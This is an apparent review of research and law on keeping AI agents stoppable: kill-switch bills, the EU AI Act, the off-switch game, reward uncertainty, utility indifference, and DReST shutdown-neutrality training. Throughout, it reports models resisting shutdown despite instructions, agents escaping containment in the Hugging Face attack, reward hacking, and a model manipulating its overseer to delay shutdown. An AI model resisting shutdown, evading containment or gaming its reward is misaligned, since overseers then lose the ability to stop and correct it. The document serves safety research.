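Perez reaches much the same conclusion as Carey from the legal side. In experiments, some models have resisted shutdown even when told not to resist. An instruction is one more thing for the model to weigh, so a law that only required agents to obey would achieve little. Perez argues that shutdown has to depend on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or get around, and that the law should specify where those controls must exist and who must provide them.

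An agent's work may run across a model provider, a cloud company, several online services and the user's own machines, so a single off switch may leave part of it running. Perez wants several places where somebody can halt the agent. A hard stop revokes its identity and permissions, a softer one takes away some of its tools, and hardware controls could stop the computation itself. Perez also wants emergency government power over the computing infrastructure, access for supervisors to the evidence they need to decide on a stop, and backup systems for when a stop fails.

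Some of the evidence is weaker than Perez's argument suggests. The agents in the Hugging Face attack broke out of their containment, which isn't the same as refusing an order to stop, yet Perez treats the attack as a sign that resistance to being stopped has moved beyond the laboratory. Perez also concedes that many experiments are artificial and that nobody knows how often models resist in practice. In one benchmark of ordinary, benign scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, and this was among the less common problems.

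The case for external layers holds even if few agents resist, because operators can't yet tell which ones will. Carey and Everitt's review, admittedly from 2023, found no algorithm that gave a system an incentive to accept correction across all the plausible toy examples. An external switch also deals with the more ordinary problem that Perez describes, in which an agent drifts into harm through small, sensible-looking steps.

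In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of such violations, with an average warning of 3.7 steps. That may be only seconds for a fast agent, so the monitor would have to suspend the agent first and then call a person. Perez allows this, since a stop doesn't have to begin with a human decision.

Adding switches also gives more people more ways to stop useful work by mistake. Perez says that any system involves a tradeoff between stopping too little and stopping too much, but the right balance depends on the job. A false alarm in the isolated training account wastes an hour, whereas one during the records conversion could destroy the records.

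### What the law requires

The United States has no law that specifically requires AI developers to maintain a stop function. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it.

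According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a company would need to be able to refuse new requests, restrict users, reduce computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut a model down completely. It might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Possible grounds for an order include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so a company might have to disable one capability before shutting anything down. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

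The bill would cover few companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would apply only if the computing used to train a system cost over $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January.

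The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the attack began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model. A company that runs a research agent on an unreleased model would have the same exemption, however autonomous the agent. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so the deadline wouldn't make them notice incidents sooner.

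Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill on 16 September and that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. His objection blocked the fast track but didn't defeat the bill. On 15 September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that there was no timetable for a vote.

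A separate House proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would apply to development as well as to systems already in use, unlike a kill switch.

The European Union has gone further by requiring, in Article 14(4)(e) of its AI Act, that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provision is law, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A research agent may not count as high-risk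 in any case.

The phrase "in a safe state" is closer to Carey and Everitt's caution than a bare demand for a kill switch. But, as Perez notes, the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may order a stop, what evidence they need or when the system may restart. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. An operator who starts a research agent today has little legal guidance on these questions and should answer them before the agent begins anything it can't safely leave half finished.

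## Building reward uncertainty and estimating what it costs

When a mechanical switch isn't enough, as with the chemistry robot, the operator needs an agent that is uncertain about what people want and uses that uncertainty when choosing what to do. Such an agent has six parts, listed here in the order in which to build them, because each relies on the ones before it.

1. A set of reward hypotheses that includes the truth. A reward hypothesis is one possible account of how good each outcome is for the people the agent serves. As evidence comes in, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted that evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the disk-clearing agent has no hypothesis in which old data matters to an auditor, it will treat every refusal on those grounds as a human error.
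2. A probability distribution over the hypotheses. An agent with only a single best guess can't have a positive Δ.
3. A model of overseer error. In the disk example, a refusal from an overseer who is wrong 10% of the time raises the chance of harm from 10% to 50%. If the agent thinks she is wrong 40% of the time, the same refusal raises it only to 14%, and the agent still expects the job to do good. If the agent thinks she is never wrong, one mistaken approval can rule out the true hypothesis for good.
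4. A planner that acts on the whole distribution. In an ordinary planning problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent behaves in exactly the same way if its designers replace the distribution over rewards with its average. That shortcut assumes the agent can't learn any more about the reward. A planner that takes it sees the disk job as worth 5 for certain, so waiting for a faultless overseer who refuses one job in ten looks worth 4.5. The planner calculates a Δ of −0.5 when the right answer is +4.
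5. A channel for asking. Without one, the agent can only act on its guess or switch itself off, so it gets 5 from the disk job when it could have had 9. The channel also has to make the agent wait. If the agent may go ahead after an hour's silence, every slow answer becomes an approval.
6. Regular calibration checks, which compare the agent's stated probabilities with what happens. Without them, nobody can tell an agent facing a 1% risk from an overconfident one facing a 10% risk.

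Nobody can guarantee that the hypotheses include the truth, and Carey's games showed how much harm one unforeseen error can do. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether a person has a utility function at all. Designs of this kind assume that she does and make the agent uncertain about which one it is. If her wishes are incomplete or inconsistent, every hypothesis in the set is false, and more evidence may only make the agent confident in the one that fits least badly. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping some probability for "none of these", but the agent then needs a rule for what to do when that probability rises, and the obvious one is to stop and ask.

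### Why the uncertainty has to be honest

Since Δ generally rises with uncertainty, a designer might want to make the agent less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a designer who has never met the robot's customer but knows how preferences vary across customers, perhaps from market research. The robot receives one noisy signal of what this customer wants, and the designer can exaggerate the robot's uncertainty by telling it that the signal is noisier than it is. The researchers varied the standard deviation of the robot's belief and measured both Δ and the average value that the customer gets.

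Δ increases with the stated uncertainty. The customer's value is highest when the stated uncertainty matches that of the true posterior, which is the uncertainty left after the robot uses its evidence correctly. Raising the stated uncertainty past that point increases Δ but lowers the customer's value. When the robot has more actions to choose from, reaching a given Δ means giving up more value.

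The location of the peak isn't surprising, because no belief is a better basis for action, on average, than the correct one. The size of the loss on either side is more useful to know. Suppose the disk job's true chance of harm is 1%, the designers make the agent assume 10%, and the overseer is wrong 10% of the time. The agent asks about every job and gets 8.87 on average, whereas running the job without asking would have been worth 9.5. The exaggeration therefore loses 0.63 a job, before counting the overseer's time. The opposite mistake, treating a 10% risk as 1%, lost 2.7 a job. When the possible loss is this large, designers who can't estimate the risk exactly should probably overestimate it.

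Exaggerating an agent's uncertainty does more harm when the agent has more options, because an agent that discounts its evidence also makes worse proposals. In the extreme case, the agent ignores its evidence and picks at random from a list of experiments, only one of which the overseer wants. It proposes the right one half the time if the list has two experiments, but only one time in twenty if it has twenty. The overseer can refuse a wrong proposal, but she still doesn't get the experiment she wanted.

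A research agent has far more than twenty possible next steps. An operator who wants it to ask more often than its actual uncertainty would lead it to should require approval for particular kinds of action instead of changing its probabilities.

### Assistance games at scale

The most developed system with most of these parts is an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained it in an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person can see. The goal here is a house blueprint, and the assistant sees only what the person builds on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid with ten types of block. Each correct change to the grid scores +1 and each wrong one −1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

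PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed at this. The basic version built none of the house and the best variant built 7%. Early in training, almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building. Assessors should look for shortcuts of this kind, which improve the score but damage the incentive.

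AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. One neural network estimates the probability of each block type at each location and predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses those predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158. In a study, 16 real people rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for an actual expert.

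Training ran for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in each of 256 simulated games, for a total of about 8.2 million steps. The planner simulated 100 continuations per step, or roughly 820 million overall. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report total GPU-hours. Once trained, the assistant did just as well without search, so most of the planner's computation took place before deployment.

The assistants' performance also depended on the model of the human used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Assistants did worst when trained with the two that learned purely to maximise the reward. Those two models completed around 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people completed 25%. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of recorded players with some planning. The recordings covered only 18 sessions with five people, which suggests that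 a modest amount of real data can help a great deal, at least in a narrow task.

Research work lacks some features that made this task manageable. The assistant's hypotheses include every house that fits the grid, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the true goal isn't among them. The score is a sum over separate blocks, so the assistant needs only a probability for each location, whereas the value of a research step usually depends on the other steps. The experiment shows that planning under reward uncertainty can scale a long way, but because the game has no off switch, it doesn't test whether the assistant would accept being stopped.

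Exact planning in assistance games is intractable in general. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games that a robot can solve exactly because one move settles what the person wants. This requires the person to choose actions that reveal her goal and the robot to interpret them on that assumption. They demonstrate this on a simple block-building task. An overseer of a research agent might do something similar by choosing her first few instructions to distinguish between the most likely misunderstandings.

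### An explicit belief in a language-model agent

Language models don't come with a list of reward hypotheses, but a designer can have one write the list. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that does this without any extra training:

1. A language model proposes several possible intents behind a user's request, five in one of the experiments, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
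2. It drafts some questions, simulates how a user with each intent would answer, and updates the weights after each simulated answer.
3. It estimates how much better its next action would be with that answer, and subtracts the cost of reading the question and replying.
4. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

This is close to calculating Δ in ordinary language. On a benchmark of household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked by about six points. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly, and on ambiguous factual questions they tended to ask for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. Giving an agent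 more time to think may therefore not make it consult people more.

REVOIR still falls short of an off-switch incentive because the agent decides what to do after the user's answer changes its weights. Neth's assistant Rob is similarly glad to hear Alice's answer but hasn't promised to abide by it. To get deference, a designer would have to make the agent propose a specific action and proceed only if the user approves.

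When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on corrections instead. That makes sense for a factual question, but a correction doesn't recover a deleted dataset. A research agent built this way needs a penalty for irreversible mistakes, or it will learn that asking is often unnecessary.

Five hypotheses are also very few. If they were independent draws from the true distribution, an intent with a 1% probability would appear on the list less than 5% of the time. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. The benchmarks used simulated users, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real users an important next step.

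### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

Much of the other work on reward uncertainty concerns training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The language model may find answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them, which researchers call reward hacking. A common defence is to train an ensemble of reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

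*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. It instead proposes using a full distribution over rewards, and derives a single effective reward for training from that distribution. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) surveys other methods, including Bayesian dropout, which disables random parts of a network to produce a spread of scores, and optimising a cautious lower estimate of the reward. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers a distribution from a few demonstrations, which would be useful when an agent moves to new work.

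These methods can make training safer, but a single combined score doesn't give an agent a reason to ask the overseer. In the disk example, an agent that maximises the average score, 5, runs the job, and one that goes by the lowest score, −40, never runs it. Neither has a reason to consult her, although she could make the job worth 9. An operator who hears that an agent has "uncertainty-aware rewards" should check whether the agent still has the reward distribution when it chooses an action.

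Ensembles also contain less information than the number of models suggests. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof that they reduce reward hacking, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that they do so in practice. But *Helping or Herding?* also found that hacking survives when all the models make similar errors, as models trained on the same initial data tend to. For J models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is

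J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four reward models counted as only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of around 0.56. At that correlation, even a hundred models would count as fewer than 1.8.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that comparing the models cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates an action by 20 points, the scores look exactly as they would if the action were 20 points better. Low disagreement is therefore no evidence that an action is safe, and an ensemble needs labels from outside. The danger grows with the number of candidates the agent considers, because it picks the one with the highest score, which may be high by mistake. Their bound on this overstatement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it rises slowly but never levels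 off.

In a test on school maths problems, ensembles of five models chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, and overstated the quality of their choices less. No weighting scheme clearly chose better answers than the plain average, so an operator probably doesn't need to design one. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, which limits how far these results generalise.

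Outside labels are expensive. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the ensemble's errors with 80 pairs of answers, but the result was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs. They also compared two outside judges from different model families, whose scores correlated at 0.42 on the maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Much research is open-ended, so a second language model is a poor substitute for an expert who knows what the overseer wants.

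### Whether an agent's stated confidence is usable

The easiest way to get probabilities is to ask the language model how confident it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were right more often when their stated confidence was higher, but that their confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the task. Even reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% about 61% of the time. Such rounding matters when harm is rare. In the disk example, an agent that rounds a 1% risk up to 5% will defer to an overseer who is wrong up to 17% of the time, although the correct threshold is about 4%. If it rounds the risk down to zero, it won't defer to any overseer who ever makes a mistake.

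Agents doing longer tasks are more clearly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested three models from late 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 programming tasks from a benchmark on which leading models then succeeded 23–44% of the time. Before starting, Gemini estimated a 99% chance of success on average. Across all models and methods, 62% of predictions on failed tasks gave a chance of success of 70% or more. Estimates were best calibrated when they came from an adversarial review of the finished work, but that is too late for an irreversible action unless the agent works on a copy.

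Retrieval tools and long contexts, both typical of research agents, seem to make this worse. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), evidence-retrieval tools such as web search systematically make agents overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey finding that an agent's stated confidence becomes more inflated and less reliable as its working context grows. An agent might therefore sound surer in its second week than on its first day without having learned anything about what people want.

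The same paper found that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but aren't probabilities until somebody recalibrates them against results. An operator can therefore use the raw scores to refer the least confident 2% of actions to a person, but needs recalibrated scores to calculate Δ.

Training may help an agent predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at them. It didn't reliably learn which attempts at a given task would fail. The clearest results come from small models in two text-based games.

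All these studies concern a model's confidence that it is right or will succeed, not its uncertainty about what people want. An agent can be 99% sure that its command will clear the disk, and be right, while having no idea whether anybody needs the data. An operator should ask the agent for two probabilities, one that the action will work and one that the overseer would object if she knew everything the agent knows.

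### What deployed agents have instead

No developer has publicly described a deployed research agent that holds an explicit probability distribution over what its users want. REVOIR is a research prototype, and Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how they might apply assistance games to language models. In their sketch, one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it.

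Deployed language-model agents are trained with rewards for helpful answers. They also have instructions, permission rules that block some actions or send them for approval, and a learned tendency to ask when a request is unclear. That tendency can be strong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, found that on complex tasks the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

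Such questions are valuable, but they may come from a trained habit, which won't necessarily change with the overseer's error rate or the size of a possible loss. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that agents working with less oversight have more room to misread what users intend. An operator who uses one of these agents is relying on its training and permissions, and should state this in a safety case.

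### An illustrative monthly budget

The figures below are invented, except for the sample size of 300, which follows from the statistics. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 consequential actions a month and refers 2% of them to an overseer, who spends ten minutes on each. An expert whose time costs $100 an hour also checks 300 of the other actions, at ten minutes each. If none of those 300 did harm, the sample is large enough to show a harm rate below 1%. Five reward models score 20 candidates for every action, at a tenth of a cent per score.

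| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Referred actions | 200, about 33 hours | $3,300 |
| Checks on unreferred actions | 300, or 50 hours | $5,000 |
| Scoring by five reward models | 1 million scores | $1,000 |
| Recalibration each time the work changes | another 50 hours, plus $2,000 to retrain the models | $7,000 |

In a month with one change of work, this comes to about 133 hours and $16,300. People's time accounts for over 80% of the cost, so cheaper computing would save little. These figures exclude the delay while the agent waits, which also reduces Δ.

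A harm rate below 1% may not be low enough, because it still allows up to 98 harmful actions among the 9,800 that nobody reviewed. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks, or 500 hours, and each recalibration takes another 500 hours. This raises the total cost to roughly $106,000. Finding out whether a research decision did harm will also probably take longer than ten minutes. At an hour each, even 300 checks would occupy nearly two full-time experts.

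The agent can also fail the test while meeting the 1% limit. If 0.5% of its actions do harm, a sample of 300 will contain no harmful actions only about 22% of the time. Finding one harmful action raises the number of checks needed to about 470, so the operator should budget for more than 300.

The number of harmful actions the overseer catches depends heavily on which actions the agent refers. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions would do harm. If the agent refers 200 at random, the overseer will see about two of the harmful ones. If it ranks actions well enough that 60 of the 200 are harmful, and she refuses all 60, the harm rate among the remaining actions falls from 1% to about 0.4%. The review takes her 33 hours in both cases, so an operator should test the agent's ranking before paying for a more elaborate reward model.

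The work of referrals and scoring grows in proportion to the number of actions, but the work of updating the agent's beliefs can grow faster. If a model rereads the whole history each time it reweights the hypotheses, doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the reading. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version that updates the hypothesis weights after each message, which avoids most of the rereading. Long runs also need more frequent recalibration, because they are more likely to include a change of work and because a growing context can inflate the agent's confidence.

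The sample of 300 doesn't grow with the run, since it depends only on the harm rate the operator wants to rule out. But a rate that is tolerable for a short run may not be for a long one. To show that a run of N actions should contain fewer than one harmful action, an expert would need about 3N clean checks. The run has only N actions to check, so the operator would also have to use evidence from earlier runs, and could do so only if the agent and the work had stayed much the same.

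### Signs that the uncertainty is only nominal

The most direct test is to change the agent's uncertainty while keeping the average gain the same. The agent is given the disk job, worth 5 on average, and another job that is certain to gain 5. If asking reduces the gain slightly and the overseer is reliable, the agent should ask about the uncertain job and do the certain one without asking. If it treats both alike, its planner is using only the average, whatever distribution its designers gave it.

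Other signs are visible in the design documents or the records:

- The reward hypotheses are rewordings of one goal, so they all recommend the same action.
- The same language model proposes the hypotheses, plays the user and judges the result. Its mistakes are then likely to agree with one another.
- The agent gives nearly the same confidence for easy and difficult jobs.
- A refusal changes nothing about the next similar proposal.
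- The overseer's error rate in the agent's model is a default that nobody has compared with her actual decisions.
- The developer has checked calibration only against whether tasks succeeded, never against whether people wanted the result.
- The last calibration check predates a change in the model, the tools or the work.

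## Using incentives that do not depend on reward uncertainty

An agent that is uncertain about its reward accepts being switched off because its overseer may know better, so this incentive weakens as the agent becomes more certain. Several researchers have looked for incentives that would last even if the agent knew exactly what people wanted. Their designs differ in what the builder has to get right, and few have been tried on anything like a research agent.

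### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes this term as varying so that the agent always expects as much utility from shutting down as from staying on.

In the disk-clearing example, suppose the overseer is wrong 10% of the time and avoiding the switch would save time worth 0.1. If the overseer stops the job, an indifferent agent receives whatever it would then have expected from carrying on. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 5 to the agent, the same as if there were no switch, and avoiding it is worth 5.1.

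| Choice | 10% chance of harm | 1% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent avoids the switch | 5.1 | 9.6 |
| Indifferent agent leaves it alone | 5 | 9.5 |
| Reward-uncertain agent leaves it alone | 7.7 | 8.87 |

The indifferent agent avoids the switch in both cases, although it gains only 0.1 by doing so. The reward-uncertain agent does not avoid the switch at first, but does so once experience has lowered the estimated chance of harm to 1%.

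If the operator protects the switch so that getting round it takes effort worth 0.2, avoiding it is worth 4.9 in the first case and 9.4 in the second. The indifferent agent has only a weak incentive to leave the switch alone, but it does so in both cases and will keep doing so however much it learns. The reward-uncertain agent still avoids the switch in the second case, because 9.4 is more than 8.87. Reward uncertainty gives a strong incentive, but it may not last.

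An operator who relies on indifference therefore has to make sure that the agent never gains by avoiding the switch, a weakness that Carey's games exposed. An indifferent agent also has no reason to maintain the switch. It wouldn't spend even 0.01 to repair a broken one, whereas the reward-uncertain agent would at first spend up to 2.7.

The compensation also has to be exact. The agent resists a stop if it is too low and has a reason to provoke one if it is too high. In a long run, the value of carrying on changes as work is finished and new work appears, so the builder needs a way to update the compensation to match. Utility indifference isn't among the three approaches to shutdown that Cullen and colleagues name as having experimental support.

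### Safely interruptible agents

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong addressed a related problem in 2016. When people interrupt an agent that is learning by trial and error, they can change what it learns.

Suppose an agent is learning which of two machines to use. A job on machine A is worth 10 and a job on B is worth 8. While technicians are working near A, an operator interrupts half the jobs there and sends the agent back to the start with nothing. Jobs on A now average 5, so the agent may learn to use B, although A is still the better machine. It might also learn to use A only when nobody is around to interrupt.

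Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Two common ones, SARSA and Q-learning, estimate the value of a step partly from the value of the next step. SARSA uses the next step the agent actually took, so each interruption lowers its estimate for machine A. Q-learning uses the best next step available, which is still to run the job, so its estimate for A stays at 10. SARSA avoids the problem if it instead uses the step the agent would have taken without the interruption. With either algorithm, the agent has to complete some jobs on A to learn that they are worth 10.

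A safely interruptible agent eventually learns to behave as if nobody would interrupt it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) states that this guarantee holds only if the agent's model of the world leaves out both the agent itself and the shutdown signals. A research agent that can read about its own monitoring system doesn't meet that condition.

The guarantee also covers less of a long deployment than it seems to. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that how an algorithm treats interruptions matters during training but not once a fixed, trained agent is deployed. A language-model agent may keep learning from its notes, but neither algorithm governs that learning. If the notes record three interruptions on one cluster, the agent may move to another cluster.

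A safely interruptible agent ignores interruptions when it learns, so if the operator keeps stopping a deletion because somebody needs the data, the agent doesn't learn to stop proposing it. In the off-switch game, the operator's refusal would be the most useful evidence the agent gets.

### Having no preference about when shutdown comes

Thornley's theorem predicts that an agent will interfere with its button if it prefers one future to the other. He proposes an agent that prefers neither. It has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of a run up to shutdown.

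Cullen and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. An agent with no preference between a one-day run and a two-day run should therefore pick a length at random and then do the best work it can in that time.

Having the agent choose its own deadline at random is mainly a way of training it. In the real world, most actions only change the probability of shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent then ranks its options by adding up how well each would do at every possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. Such an agent won't give up anything to make a longer run more likely. Cullen and colleagues compare it to a person who is certain that she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment.

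The training method, called DReST, gives the agent less reward for choosing the same length again and again. The agent attempts the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. For collecting a coin worth c on attempt i, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. On the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. An agent that remembered its earlier choices would alternate between lengths. This agent can't remember them, so its best policy is to choose at random. Dividing by m removes any extra reward for choosing the length with more coins.

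Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple agents that collected coins on a grid. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural-network agents on 976 small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown, and tested them on 200 others. They scored neutrality by how randomly an agent chose between episode lengths, so an agent equally likely to choose either of two lengths would score 1. The DReST agents scored about 0.75, and agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.

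Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, was also trained with DReST on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of such grids. On 1,000 new descriptions, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. Without DReST, it chose the long run every time.

In a further test, the model could gain time by influencing a human overseer. DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. A model that had only learned to choose at random would do so about 50% of the time, so the reduction is less reassuring than it seems.

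The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test, with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models could make a longer run more likely, but only by getting a worse score at each length. DReST training cut Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. Random choice can't explain Llama's fall. In control tests, Qwen behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but Llama became less likely to delay shutdown even when delaying it improved its score at every length.

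These results suggest that the pattern may carry over to unfamiliar questions, but answering a multiple-choice question is very different from doing a week of research. Training on long jobs would also take a lot of agent time. The experiments used 32 attempts at each task, so a single week-long task would take 32 weeks.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that this kind of training sacrifices too much performance to prevent a danger that nobody has yet shown to be serious. Suppose an agent can collect coins worth 2 in a short run or 4 in a long run. A neutral agent averages 3, while an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 4. If the long run offers 100, the neutral agent averages 51. It still gets a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of "usefulness", which compares its result with the best possible for the length it chose.

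Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he'd be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. That person ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail, just as the agent ignores its effect on how long it runs. Thorstad adds that the loss can be made arbitrarily large. This is true of the number of coins lost, but an agent choosing evenly between two lengths can't lose more than half of what was available.

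Cullen and colleagues' paper, which came out before Thorstad's, accepts that expected coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. But an agent that maximised them would have to prefer the longer run, which is what the training is meant to prevent. Their case for accepting the cost has several parts:

- In uncertain settings, a neutral agent should work as well as any other agent that can't affect its chance of shutdown.
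- On new grids, their neural-network agents scored 11% and 18% higher for usefulness than ordinary ones, perhaps because random choices discouraged them from memorising the training grids.
- The grid agents overtook ordinary ones within the first tenth of training, though the small language model took much longer than usual to reach a perfect score.
- Neutrality is a backstop. If an agent has learned the wrong goals, it should still accept being stopped, and trainers can reward neutrality accurately because they can easily see how long a run lasted.

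The higher usefulness scores don't address Thorstad's objection, because the measure leaves out the coins that the agent misses by choosing a short run. The claim about uncertain settings does address it, but Cullen and colleagues haven't tested that claim yet.

For a research agent, the loss may be small if the operator decides how long the job lasts and extends it when the work is going well. But if a crash counts as a shutdown, an agent that won't give up anything to keep running also has no reason to fix a memory leak that will crash it on the third day. The operator would have to do that kind of maintenance or reward the agent separately for doing it.

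Hudson criticises the proposal for a different reason. Because the agent ignores how likely each length is, it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command, such as one in a million, as though survival were guaranteed.

| Plan for the last hours | If it stops tonight | If it keeps running | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare tomorrow's experiments | 6 | 12 | 18 |

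An ordinary agent hands over the work, because it will almost certainly stop. The neutral agent compares the sums and spends its last hours preparing to continue tomorrow, even though it has been told to stop. This loses 4. The designers can give some lengths more weight than others, but they fix the weights in advance, so the stop order doesn't change them. The problem disappears only if survival is impossible, which gives the operator another reason to have a reliable mechanical switch.

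### Five ranked utilities

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces the single objective with five. In order of priority, the agent gets credit for:

1. waiting for approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with the weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for breaking a rule. In the file-deletion game, where no payoff is larger than 5, weights of 24, 20, 12, 11 and 1 would be enough if every irreversible step received the full penalty. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting, so running legacy code without asking gains 1.5 on the task but loses 2 × 24 = 48. The agent therefore asks, regardless of what each side knows or how often the human makes mistakes.

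For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to wait. This guarantee is much stronger than the one reward uncertainty provides, but it requires the agent to wait before every action. At ten minutes each, approving the 10,000 monthly actions in the earlier budget would take an overseer almost 1,700 hours instead of 33. A builder could exempt routine actions, but the proof wouldn't cover them.

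The guarantee for many rounds is far weaker. In the July 2025 version, the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

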